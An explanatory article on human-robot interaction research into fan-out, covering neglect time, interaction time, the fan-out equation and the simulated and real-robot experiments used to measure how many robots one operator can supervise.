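# How many robots one operator can supervise: fan-out, neglect tolerance and interaction time

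## One operator, several robots

In the study of human-robot interaction, fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle at once. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to predict it from how long a robot keeps working usefully by itself and how much of the operator's time it takes whenever it needs attention. Most of this work concerns ground robots and drones, but people who run several language-model software agents simultaneously now face a similar question.

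Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) describes a world of trees and rocks in which robots must touch every target as soon as possible. The simplest robot takes a direction and a distance from the operator and drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle. Suppose the operator sends one robot towards a gap in the trees, then turns to a second on the far side of the map, works out where it is and sends it off too. By then the first robot may have drifted left and stopped against a tree, or its faulty odometer may have let it run too far, into a dead end among the rocks. The operator has to return to it, see what happened and give it a new heading. With more robots, some stand idle while the operator is busy with others, and past a certain number, adding another robot doesn't improve performance.

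*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes an experiment with a fuller version of such a task. Participants had eight minutes to remove as many objects as possible from a maze, using simulated robots that mapped it as they moved. To command a robot, a participant clicked its button and dragged its goal icon to a spot on the map. The robot then planned and displayed a path, which the participant could alter with the mouse. When a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a particular city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying an object in video or laser data. Participants lost a point for each robot still in the maze at the end. They could control only one robot at a time, so warning indicators beside the buttons showed which robots had reached their goals or were carrying an object but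 had no order to leave.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The operator gives the machine a goal, monitors it as it works and intervenes when something has to change. The idea owes a great deal to Thomas Sheridan. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues still ranked his book as the most important treatment of the subject. In Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information".

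Crandall and Cummings describe an operator's supervision of a robot as two control loops. In the upper loop, the robot sends information about its status and surroundings to an interface, and the operator reads it and sends instructions back. In the lower loop, the robot combines those instructions with its own sensor readings and acts on the world. Each robot in a team has both loops, but the operator can attend to only one upper loop at a time. The other robots must rely on their lower loops alone until the operator returns to them.

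When an operator drives a robot by joystick, a form of teleoperation, the lower loop does very little. The operator steers continuously, and the robot soon becomes useless if the operator looks away. Olsen and Wood give the example of a car, whose driver steers nearly all the time it is moving, so nobody can drive two cars at once. Their opposite example is a manufacturing robot, which does nothing useful during a day of setup and then runs for days or months.

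Crandall and colleagues compared three ways of guiding a simulated robot through a maze. In the first, the operator steered with a joystick while the robot kept itself clear of obstacles. In the second, the operator told the robot what to do at the next intersection, such as turn left. In the third, the operator set a series of waypoints and the robot tried to drive through them. They call each combination of a robot's autonomy and the interface used to command it an interaction scheme. They consider autonomy and interface together because both affect how long the operator can leave the robot alone and how long the operator must spend on it after returning.

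Supervisory control was already the standard way to deal with the delay between sending a command to a distant robot and seeing its effect. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) put that delay at about 45 minutes for a robot on Mars, 5 seconds for one on the Moon and half a second between their own laptop and the robot it controlled. They observed that an operator who turns from robot A to robot B also creates a delay in controlling robot A, though by choice. A robot that can cope with a slow link can therefore also cope with a busy operator, so designers could use methods from remote operation to control several robots.

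### The service cycle and the basic terms

An operator supervising several robots repeatedly attends to each one, instructs it, leaves it and returns. Crandall and colleagues describe how a robot's performance rises while the operator works with it and declines after the operator turns to something else. Performance may keep declining briefly after the operator returns, because the operator must first find out what state the robot is in. To keep performance above some minimum, the operator therefore has to return slightly before it falls to that level.

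Interaction time is the time the operator spends on one robot in one such episode. Moving the mouse or joystick usually accounts for little of it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich divide the episode into choosing which robot to serve, regaining the context of that robot, planning what it should do next and expressing the plan through the interface. Regaining context can be laborious. An operator who switches to a robot's front camera sees what is ahead of the robot but has to remember or search again for what is behind it and to either side. If the robots differ in ability, the operator also has to recall what this one can do. Crandall and Cummings instead measure interaction time from when the operator begins to take in the robot's situation, and they count the choice of robot separately, as switching time.

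Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Someone must choose that level, and a stricter choice gives the same robot a shorter neglect time. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot stops sooner where trees and rocks are close together.

Neglect time depends on neglect tolerance, which is how slowly a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it. Researchers plot this decline as a neglect curve. But Olsen and Goodrich sometimes use "neglect tolerance" to mean neglect time itself, and Crandall and colleagues use it to mean neglect time and interaction time together.

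A robot can also be working effectively when it isn't safe to ignore. For example, an operator who suspects that the odometer is wrong may watch the robot until it finishes the current leg of its route. The robot makes progress throughout, but the operator gains no time for the other robots. Olsen and Wood therefore distinguish neglect time from activity time, which is how long a robot acts effectively on one instruction, whether or not the operator would trust it unwatched.

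An operator can supervise more robots when each one needs attention rarely and briefly, so fan-out rises with neglect time and falls with interaction time. The fan-out equation makes this relation exact. "Fan-out" also refers to a measured number, which experimenters find by giving an operator more and more robots until the team stops getting better at its task. The predicted and measured values can differ, and much of the later research deals with the gap between them.

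### Why the question arose

When this research began, one robot usually needed several people. According to *Teams*, a chapter of Goodrich and Schultz's survey of human-robot interaction, two or more people typically managed a search-and-rescue robot, each with a special role. An uncrewed aircraft typically needed a pilot for navigation and control and a second person for the cameras and other payload. In 2007 Crandall and Cummings wrote that most human-robot teams in operation still required several people for a single robot. They wanted one person to supervise several robots because this would cut costs, extend what people can do and make the whole system more effective.

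Progress in autonomy made it seem possible for one operator to supervise several robots. Once a robot could drive to a waypoint by itself, its operator had spare time, and Crandall and colleagues proposed using that time to supervise more robots. Olsen and Wood argued that autonomy is worth having because it expands human capacity, and that fan-out measures how far a robot's automation extends one person's attention.

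Olsen and Goodrich called robots that work with no human intervention an interesting but marginal goal, since people want machines that do what they ask when they ask it. Goodrich and colleagues also described a practical obstacle, offering the rule of thumb that a robot can handle a narrower range of tasks as its autonomy increases. In their own system, which ran two small wheeled robots from a laptop, a robot in the fully autonomous mode tolerated a great deal of neglect but could only wander about and map its surroundings, which is little of what an operator might want.

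Some researchers doubted that how many robots one person can operate was the right question. *Teams* reports an argument by the robotics researcher Robin Murphy that search and rescue needs at least two operators, because of the demands of the task, the form of the robot and the need to protect the people running it. Field trials with mature technology strongly supported this view. Others held that one person could manage more than one robot if the autonomy was good enough, though a second person might still have to interpret the sensor data. A third group considered the problem ill-formed where robots mainly gather information. One proposal was to ask instead how many people it takes to run a given number of robots efficiently, with operators handing robots over to one another as needed. These disagreements are partly about what counts as operating a robot, since a person may be able to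 keep six robots moving but have no time to look properly at what their cameras show.

### A short history

Much of this work began in the computer science department of Brigham Young University in Utah. Goodrich and colleagues introduced the neglect graph there in 2001 to sketch how a robot's effectiveness drops when the operator turns away. The group then tested four control systems with different amounts of autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, who were outside the group, described those experiments in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). They reported that the more autonomous robots suffered less from neglect, and that a separate mathematical model of handing control between people and machines gave the same qualitative pattern. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (2003), Crandall and Goodrich named neglect tolerance and interface efficiency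 as the two components of a team's efficiency. Olsen and Goodrich set out fan-out as a metric the same year, Olsen and Wood tested it on simulated robots in 2004, and Crandall and colleagues showed in 2005 how to estimate it without running whole teams of every size. By 2007 researchers had corrected the measure to include the time robots spend waiting for the operator. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues revisited it for humanoid soccer robots in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010). The most recent revision, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues including Goodrich, separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the operator thinks it can.

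### The simplest case

The original model covers a deliberately simple case, defined by three assumptions, in which one operator controls several independent robots and interacts with each as needed. Wang and colleagues also treat this as the simplest case in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006).

The robots are identical, so one neglect time and one interaction time describe the whole team, and the operator never has to adjust to a robot with different abilities.

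The model assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, which Crandall and colleagues define to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. This condition is hard to meet even in a laboratory. In one of their experiments, each participant guided two robots with separate goals, but the robots still helped each other slightly because two explored the shared maze faster than one. A later trial used three robots, any of which could collect any goal. In the more complex mazes, participants whose robots needed frequent instructions took advantage of this by stationing the robots in different regions, waiting for a goal to appear near one of them and ignoring the rest. They finished much faster than the model predicted.

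The older models assume that the operator serves one robot at a time and sends each instruction to a single robot. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, counts this among their structural limits, since they do not cover an operator who can command a whole group at once. Elara and colleagues object to the further assumption that the operator moves from robot to robot in sequence, as performance requires, without false alarms. In practice, an operator may attend to a robot that was working well, which takes time from the others.

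## Measuring neglect tolerance and interaction time

Goodrich and colleagues sketched a neglect curve in 2001, before they had measured one. They planned a first experiment in which a person would drive a robot around the top floor of their building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens. Over the next four years, the Brigham Young group developed this plan into a method for estimating neglect time and interaction time in seconds.

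### From a neglect curve to a neglect time

A neglect curve plots a robot's performance against the time since the operator last attended to it. Drawing one requires a measure of performance at each moment, because a total such as completion time is known only at the end. Crandall and Goodrich divide the work a robot does in a short interval by the most it could have done. Their simulated robots had a top speed of 30 inches per second, so in half a second a robot could get at most 15 inches closer to its goal. If it gets 6 inches closer, its performance is 0.4, and if it moves away, negative.

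Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot driving into a dead end can get closer to its target quickly, and so look effective while its route to the target is getting longer. Crandall and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2005 study by measuring distance along the shortest open route through the maze. By that measure, a robot that enters a dead end is moving away from its goal, even if the goal is just behind the wall.

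On any single run, the neglect curve of the simple robot that drives until it meets an obstacle drops abruptly, because the robot makes full progress until it stops and none afterward. It stops sooner on some runs than on others. Olsen and Goodrich assume that the distance to the next obstacle follows a bell curve, so averaging over many runs gives a smooth decline. For this robot, the height of the averaged curve at 30 seconds is the share of runs in which it is still moving at that time.

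To get a neglect time, the researcher chooses the lowest acceptable performance and finds the moment when the curve falls below it. Suppose the simple robot stops after 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and each interaction takes the operator 10 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when the threshold moves along one curve:

| Lowest acceptable performance | Neglect time | Average performance while neglected | Share of the operator's time |
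|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full speed | 40 seconds | 90% | 20% |
| 80% of full speed | 32 seconds | 96% | 24% |
| 90% of full speed | 27 seconds | 98% | 27% |

The robot is the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% cuts its neglect time by about a third and makes it more demanding to supervise, but improves performance modestly. The last column is robot attention demand, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time.

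With a threshold of 50%, half of these robots have already stopped when the operator returns. Crandall and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead set the threshold by confidence, for example by requiring 90% confidence that the robot won't fail. For a robot that either moves at full speed or stands still, that rule gives the 27 seconds in the bottom row.

The studies used different thresholds. Crandall and Goodrich used 50% of peak expected performance in 2003, while the 2005 study adjusted the threshold until a robot's average performance over a cycle of service and neglect was about 0.30. Neglect times from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same rule. They also mean little without a measure of how well the robot does its task. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could lengthen the simple robot's neglect time just by slowing it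 down, because it would take longer to reach the next obstacle.

Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect tolerance. A researcher can put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes acceptable progress. This measures the robot and its surroundings without involving an operator's judgment. The researcher can also watch people use the robot and measure the time from one instruction until either the next instruction or the point when progress drops below the threshold. The second method gives shorter times when operators step in early because they have noticed a dead end ahead or don't trust the robot.

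### The recovery curve and interaction time

A second curve, which the Brigham Young group calls interface efficiency, plots performance against the time since the operator returned to the robot. After a delay while the operator works out what is going on, performance rises as the new instructions take effect. The starting level depends on how long the operator was away, so each length of neglect has its own curve.

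Formally, interaction time is the expected time an operator needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. In practice, Crandall and colleagues first found the neglect time that matched their threshold, then averaged the lengths of the interactions that followed neglect of that duration. The threshold therefore determines both times. A lower threshold allows longer neglect, but the interaction afterwards may also take longer. The table above leaves out this effect because it holds interaction time at 10 seconds.

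In his master's thesis, *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, Crandall (2003) assumes that every interaction restores expected performance to its peak, however long the robot has been neglected. This simplifies joining the two curves into a repeating cycle. Each period of neglect then starts from the same performance level, so one neglect curve is enough for a given robot in given surroundings.

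A design choice can also change neglect time and interaction time together. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might reason well and run for a long time unattended, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator has less free time than before. A long neglect time is therefore not enough to show that a robot is easy to supervise.

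### Complexity and chance

Both curves depend on the complexity of the surroundings, which is not the same as their size. Olsen and Goodrich note that expanding their world of trees and rocks to contain thousands of obstacles would not change the neglect curve, as long as the obstacles were no closer together.

Crandall and Goodrich used the robot's sensors to estimate complexity as a number between 0 and 1. They combined the number of paths open to the robot with signs of clutter, such as how often it changed direction or speed. One of their mazes scored 0.373, and a visibly easier one scored 0.216. They admit that the measure is partly subjective and varies slightly with how the robot moves.

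Even at a fixed level of complexity, the same instruction can keep a robot busy for 50 seconds on one occasion and 10 on another. Crandall and Goodrich therefore treat performance as a random process, which means that each moment has a range of possible performance values with different probabilities. In the notation of Crandall's thesis, performance *p* is

*p* = *V*<sub>S</sub>(π; *t*<sub>on</sub>, *c*, *t*<sub>N</sub>) while the operator serves the robot, and

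*p* = *V*<sub>N</sub>(π; *t*<sub>off</sub>, *c*) while the operator neglects it.

Here π is the interaction scheme, *c* is the complexity of the surroundings, *t*<sub>on</sub> is the time since service began, *t*<sub>off</sub> is the time since it ended, and *t*<sub>N</sub> is how long the robot was neglected beforehand. Neglect time and interaction time are averages taken from these distributions. An operator who always returns after exactly the average neglect time will reach some robots too early and others too late.

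Estimating the distributions takes a lot of data. Crandall and Goodrich sorted their measurements into half-second steps of time and steps of 0.05 in complexity. One minute of neglect therefore covers 2,400 cells, even without further dividing the data by the length of the previous neglect. Even with 40 participants, they had to smooth the data across neighboring cells, and they concluded that such studies can be very time-consuming and sometimes impractical. In his thesis, Crandall proposes a way to approximate the curves from only a few experiments.

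### Giving the operator something else to do

An operator with one robot and nothing else to do will tend to watch it, so the experimenter has to give the operator a reason to look away. The group used secondary tasks, which occupy the operator's attention while the robot runs unattended.

Crandall's thesis reports an early test in which four people drove a real robot around a university building. They used a joystick with the right hand and answered two-digit arithmetic problems with the left. Each person tried both direct control and shared control, in which the robot combined the joystick direction with its sonar readings to avoid obstacles. With shared control, they spent 57% of the time on arithmetic, compared with 38% with direct control. They also reached 85% of the maximum possible driving performance instead of 63%, and answered 83% of the problems correctly instead of 74%.

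Every participant did better with shared control on every measure, though one participant's time spent on arithmetic hardly changed (63% against 62%). Four people is a very small sample. The design also couldn't produce a neglect curve, because participants chose when to look away. It gave one average per person for each control method, with no record of how performance changed between, say, 5 and 30 seconds of neglect.

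In the main study, published in 2003 and again in 2005, the experimenters controlled the length of neglect. The participants were 40 undergraduates in computer science and engineering who had never driven the robots. Each completed three ten-minute sessions, guiding simulated robots through mazes to a series of goals. Operators could work with a robot for as long as they thought necessary before pressing a button to leave it. The computer then locked them out of that robot for a random neglect time. Meanwhile, they worked with a second robot or, when both were locked, did arithmetic.

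The neglect times had to be long enough for performance to approach zero, so they differed by control method. They ranged from 10 to 60 seconds for robots following waypoints and from 5 to 30 seconds for point-to-point control, in which the operator tells the robot what to do at the next intersection. For teleoperated robots, the neglect time was always 10 seconds. Operators had little reason to leave a teleoperated robot voluntarily, so the computer ended each of those interactions after 10 seconds. The interaction times for teleoperation therefore partly reflect the experimenters' choice.

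### Comparing the ways of control

At a complexity of 0.35, teleoperation brought a neglected robot back to peak performance within a few seconds, while point-to-point and waypoint control took about ten seconds longer. But after 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under teleoperation and point-to-point control had reached or were approaching zero.

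Crandall and colleagues then compared how much attention each method needed to keep average performance at about 0.30. Teleoperation took nearly all the operator's time, and point-to-point control took much more of it than waypoint control. At most levels of complexity, waypoint control needed shorter and less frequent interactions than point-to-point control. Point-to-point control also worsened most as the mazes became more complex, because the operator had to give a new instruction at almost every turn. In simple mazes, however, the extra attention gave point-to-point control higher average performance.

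These numbers came from a simulator in which the robots' positions were always known exactly. To see whether the method would work outside it, Crandall and colleagues ran a smaller study with a real robot in a condemned building, with boxes as obstacles. Eight students with some experience of driving the robot played Tetris as the secondary task. This time point-to-point control reached a higher peak than waypoint control, though it still declined faster under neglect. The researchers attributed the change mainly to the robot's poor estimates of its own position, so a waypoint placed on the map didn't always match the intended spot in the building. The method worked in both settings, but a designer who relied on the simulated curves would have overrated waypoints.

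Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, tested a more autonomous method called region-of-interest control. The operator drops a marker on the map, and the robot plans a route there. If the area is unexplored, the robot estimates which path is most likely to lead to it. Thirteen people used this method and point-to-point control in six five-minute sessions, again with arithmetic and a second robot as secondary tasks.

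With both methods, a robot performed better as the operator gave it a larger share of attention, up to a point beyond which more attention made it perform worse. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which ten people each controlled three robots by teleoperation, point-to-point control or region-of-interest control. In general, less autonomy allowed better performance but increased the operator's workload. No method was best for every purpose, and the useful comparison was between the performance each one allowed and the attention it required.

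### What a log file misses

An interaction has four parts: switching to the robot, regaining its context, planning, and issuing the command. A log of mouse clicks and joystick movements captures only some of the last part, because it misses the time before the first click when the operator translates an intention such as "go around that rock" into the settings the interface accepts. Olsen and Goodrich think this translation usually takes more effort than the physical input.

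Such a log doesn't directly record when an operator is regaining context or planning. An operator who stares at the screen for eight seconds may be studying the robot's surroundings or daydreaming. Eye-tracking can help tell these apart, but Olsen and Goodrich considered it hard to use in many places where robots work.

The secondary-task experiments partly avoided the problem by timing each interaction from when the computer assigned the robot to when the operator pressed a button to signal they were finished. This interval includes silent thinking as well as clicks, but it doesn't separate the time spent gaining context from the time spent planning. Crandall and colleagues estimated switching cost from the delay before performance began to climb, but warned that this estimate might not always be accurate.

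Another way is to work backwards from the operator's free time, the fraction of the task during which the robot needs no attention. If *FT* is this fraction, Olsen and Goodrich give

*IT* = *NT* × (1 − *FT*) / *FT*.

If a robot has a neglect time of 40 seconds and leaves its operator free 80% of the time, its interaction time is 10 seconds. Researchers cannot observe free time directly, so they substitute a score on a secondary task, such as the number of arithmetic problems solved. The result is no longer in seconds, but it can still show whether one interface takes less effort than another.

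### From one robot to a team

Measuring one robot at a time is useful only if the results also hold for a team. In their 2003 team study, Crandall and colleagues used the curves from their 13 participants to predict how well other people would manage three robots. Each robot had a set of possible pairs of neglect time and interaction time, each pair with an average performance. They discarded any combination of pairs that required more than 100% of the operator's time, then chose the remaining one with the highest average performance across the team. In effect, they assumed that operators would divide their attention as well as possible.

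They converted this performance into a completion time by dividing the distance a robot had to travel by its predicted average speed. For example, if the predicted performance was 0.5, a robot with a top speed of 30 inches per second would average 15 inches per second and take 200 seconds to travel 3,000 inches.

A second group of 23 people (24 in the 2005 account) then guided teams of three robots until they had collected nine goals. The researchers tested every mix of point-to-point and region-of-interest control at three levels of complexity. In general, teams with more region-of-interest robots finished sooner, both in the predictions and in the trials. The predicted times were close to the observed ones except in the complex mazes, where teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted. Even there, the predicted and observed rankings of the teams were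 almost the same.

This is fair evidence that measurements on single robots can help a designer choose between control methods, but weaker evidence that the predicted times are accurate. There were only 9 to 15 trials of each combination, and the data were not statistically significant, according to the 2005 paper. The large errors also occurred where operators had the most to do. There, the model had predicted that two robots would do as well as three, and the operators coped by stationing robots around the maze, so the tasks were no longer independent.

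More generally, measurements on one robot leave out the effects of supervising several. With more robots, the operator must remember more situations and search longer for the robot that needs help. Olsen and Goodrich reported preliminary experiments that strongly suggested interaction effort grows with the number of robots. They reasoned that the effort of finding a robot to serve would grow somewhere between logarithmically and linearly with that number, and that finding the best one could take longer still. Planning depends much less on team size, because the operator plans for one robot at a time.

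The experimenters partly allowed for this by often having participants guide another robot as the secondary task. The measured interaction times therefore include some of the time it takes to return to a robot after working on a different one. But the computer always decided which task came next, so the measurements exclude the time an operator would spend choosing. They also exclude the time a robot spends waiting because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

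These omissions should make the predictions too optimistic, yet in the team study the serious errors were in the other direction. The omitted delays may not have been small, though, because the operators saved time by letting any robot collect any goal, which could have hidden the time they lost to searching and remembering. Separating the two effects would require giving the robots independent tasks and measuring interaction time at several team sizes. Three robots are also too few to show how steeply the delays increase with team size. Olsen and Goodrich expected regaining context to be the main limit in larger teams, however capable the robots became.

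## The fan-out equation

A designer can use one robot's neglect time and interaction time to estimate how many identical robots would fully occupy an operator. Olsen and Goodrich published the calculation in 2003. A year later, Olsen and Wood changed one of its terms and tested the revised version in simulated searches.

### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Suppose an operator can leave a robot alone for nine minutes and then has to spend one minute on it. Each cycle lasts ten minutes, and the robot takes up one of them. This share is its robot attention demand:

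*RAD* = *IT* / (*IT* + *NT*) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

The operator's free time is whatever remains:

*FT* = 1 − *RAD* = 0.9.

If one robot takes a tenth of the operator's time, ten robots take all of it. Fan-out is therefore the reciprocal of robot attention demand:

*FO* = 1 / *RAD* = *NT* / *IT* + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10.

As Crandall and colleagues explain, the ratio *NT* / *IT* is the number of other robots an operator can serve while neglecting one, and the "plus one" is the neglected robot itself. Suppose each robot needs one minute of attention and can then be left alone for nine. The operator serves the first robot for a minute, then nine others for a minute each, and returns to the first when it needs attention again. With an eleventh robot, each would go ten minutes without attention, one minute longer than it can be left alone.

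Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds raises fan-out to 19, and so does doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes, because fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. However, the operator would change robots every 30 seconds and return to each one every nine and a half minutes with the shorter interaction time, but change every minute and return every 19 minutes with the longer neglect time. Neither improvement helps much if a robot tolerates almost no neglect. With a neglect time of 2 seconds and an interaction time of 10, fan-out is 1.2, and either change raises it only to 1.4.

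Olsen and Goodrich advised designers to reduce interaction effort if they want one person to control several robots of given abilities. They also pointed out that an autonomous robot with a long neglect time may still need a great deal of human work, because engineers may have to reprogram it repeatedly to improve its performance. If this reprogramming counts as interaction, the robot runs unattended for only a small fraction of the time people spend on it.

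Crandall and colleagues extended the reasoning to teams of different robots. Such a team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve the others. Suppose robot A needs four minutes of attention after every 30 minutes alone, and robot B needs one minute after every three. Together they take up only about 37% of the operator's time, but the team isn't feasible because robot B will sometimes need help while the operator is busy with robot A.

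### Activity time in place of neglect time

Olsen and Wood first tested the equation with neglect times measured without an operator, but the results didn't fit. They reviewed videotapes of people using the robots and found that these times were much too long, because operators stepped in early and often set only nearby goals. The researchers also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention to it.

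They therefore switched to activity time, which they could measure without knowing what the operator was thinking. They timed each robot from one command until it either stopped making progress or received another command, and averaged the results across all robots. The equation became

*FO* = *AT* / *IT*.

Activity time is related to neglect time by

*AT* = *O* × *IT* + *NT*,

where *O* is the overlap, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. *O* is close to 1 for a car and 0 for a factory robot that stands idle during setup. Substituting this expression into the new equation gives

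*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + *O*.

The two versions therefore agree only when the robot works throughout each interaction. With a neglect time of nine minutes and an interaction time of one minute, fan-out is 10 if the robot keeps working while the operator instructs it and 9 if it stands still. A difference of one robot matters much more when fan-out is close to 1 than in a team of ten.

### Working backward to interaction effort

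Olsen and Wood still couldn't measure interaction time directly, because much of it is thinking. But they could measure fan-out. They gave operators more robots than anyone could use, counted the active ones at regular intervals and took the average. Then they rearranged the equation to get

*IE* = *AT* / *FO*.

They called the result interaction effort. They treated it as a unitless number for comparing interfaces because they didn't claim to have measured either quantity exactly. Olsen and Goodrich's corresponding formula, based on neglect time, is *IE* = *NT* / (*FO* − 1).

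When activity time and fan-out come from the same session, interaction effort is the average time between commands. Suppose an operator gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds on average. That adds up to 3,000 seconds of robot activity, or an average of five active robots at any moment. Interaction effort is then 15 / 5 = 3 seconds, the same as the 600 / 200 = 3 seconds between commands. This holds whatever the operator is doing between commands, so an inattentive operator has a high interaction effort even if the interface is excellent.

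Calculating interaction effort can't confirm the fan-out equation, so Olsen and Wood tested it by giving people different robots with the same interface. If the equation is right, more capable robots should have longer activity times and proportionally higher fan-outs, while interaction effort stays the same.

### The simulated searches

The task was to touch every target in a randomly generated maze as quickly as possible. The operator dragged a small square to set each robot's goal, and the robot tried to reach it. The researchers compared three types of robot:

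- The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
- The bounce robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer, but it never backed up, so dead ends trapped it.
- The plan robot could see obstacles within a certain radius and planned the shortest way around them. It could avoid small dead ends but not those larger than its field of view.

The first participants were paid university students, who practiced for about 30 minutes with each type. These trials revealed what Olsen and Wood call task saturation, in which the task has too little work for the number of robots the operator could control. All the robots started in one corner, where they crowded each other, and participants concentrated on the robots in front instead of bringing up the rest. The researchers then spread the starting positions around the edge of the maze. They also hid unexplored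 areas, because participants needed fewer robots when they could see the targets from the start. The number of active robots still fell towards the end of each session as the targets ran out.

Some students made little effort and had low fan-outs, even though the videotapes showed they could have done better. The researchers replaced the individual sessions with races among eight people, with cash prizes for the first three places. Fan-out became much higher and more uniform. Measured fan-out therefore depends partly on how hard the operator tries.

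In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets, and obstacles covered 35% of the maze. The second had fewer obstacles. The third repeated the first on a lower-resolution display, so participants had to scroll to see the whole maze.

| Competition | Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
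| | Bounce | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| | Plan | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 22% obstacles | Simple | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| | Bounce | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| | Plan | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |
| 35% obstacles, with scrolling | Simple | not reported | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| | Bounce | not reported | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| | Plan | not reported | 3.97 | 3.63 |

In the first competition, activity time was 3.3 times as long for the plan robot as for the simple one, and fan-out was 3.5 times as high. Interaction effort barely changed, as the equation predicts, and Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant differences in it among the three robot types in either competition. With fewer obstacles, activity time and fan-out rose for every robot.

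This is good support for rough proportionality between activity time and fan-out, but weaker support for constant interaction effort. With only eight participants, a real difference in effort could easily have gone undetected. In the second competition, interaction effort was about 26% higher for the bounce robot than for the plan robot. That difference is as large as the increase scrolling caused for those two robots in the third competition, which the researchers took as evidence of a worse interface.

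One result from the third competition also contradicted the equation. Interaction effort was significantly higher for the simple robot than for the other two, although the interface was the same. The simple robot's fan-out was barely above 1, so participants gave nearly all their attention to one robot. Olsen and Wood observed that they spent most of this time entering commands and very little of it planning.

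The researchers held a fourth competition to study this effect, varying the speed of two types of robot. Slowing a robot lengthens its activity time without making it more intelligent. The last column below multiplies fan-out by speed to give a rough idea of how much ground the robots covered together.

| Robot | Speed | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort | Fan-out × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
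| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bounce | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

Slower robots had higher fan-outs, as expected. At the highest speed, participants couldn't keep even one simple robot moving all the time, so fan-out fell below 1. Olsen and Goodrich's version of the equation cannot give a value below 1, because it always adds 1.

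For the bounce robot, interaction effort fell by 28% from the slowest speed to the fastest. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the drop in fan-out, since an operator with fewer active robots spends less time monitoring them and regaining their context. If so, interaction time depends on the number of robots and can't enter the equation as a fixed property of the interface.

The last column also shows why a higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Slowing the simple robot from 9 to 3 nearly tripled its fan-out, but the robots together covered about the same amount of ground. Slowing the bounce robot from 15 to 3 also nearly tripled its fan-out, but the ground covered fell by almost half.

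### Three numbers called fan-out

Researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots the equation predicts, the team size at which performance stops improving, or the largest team that still meets a required standard. These numbers can differ for the same operator and robots.

Researchers can predict fan-out from trials in which each operator works with only one robot. In *Plan or not* (2014), each of 19 volunteers worked with a simulated humanoid robot to report casualties in a damaged office building while also solving visual puzzles. Some had a robot that could plan its own route through the remaining rooms. It displayed its next action and went ahead if the operator didn't respond within ten seconds. The others had a robot that listed its possible actions and waited for a choice. From the share of time the volunteers spent interacting with the robot, the researchers calculated a fan-out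 of 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without it. In the fan-out equation, these values correspond to attention demands of about 43% and 60%.

Planning freed some of the operator's time, and the teams with planning robots reported more rooms. But no one tried to manage two of these robots, so the results don't show that anyone could. The volunteers with planning robots also rated their mental workload no lower than the others did, even though the robots took up less of their time.

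*The observed plateau.* To find the plateau, experimenters have to test many people at each team size. Olsen and Wood drew a curve to illustrate the idea, but they didn't run the experiment, and their fan-outs are averages of the number of active robots. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014) credit them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but no such result appears in Olsen and Wood's data. Becker and colleagues add that some tasks have no plateau.

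The largest team that one operator can supervise to a given standard depends on how high the standard is. In the invented example from the previous section, raising the lowest acceptable performance from 50% to 90% of full speed increased the robot's attention demand from 20% to 27%. This lowers the predicted fan-out from 5 to 3.7, so an employer who requires 90% would assign each operator three robots instead of the five possible at 50%.

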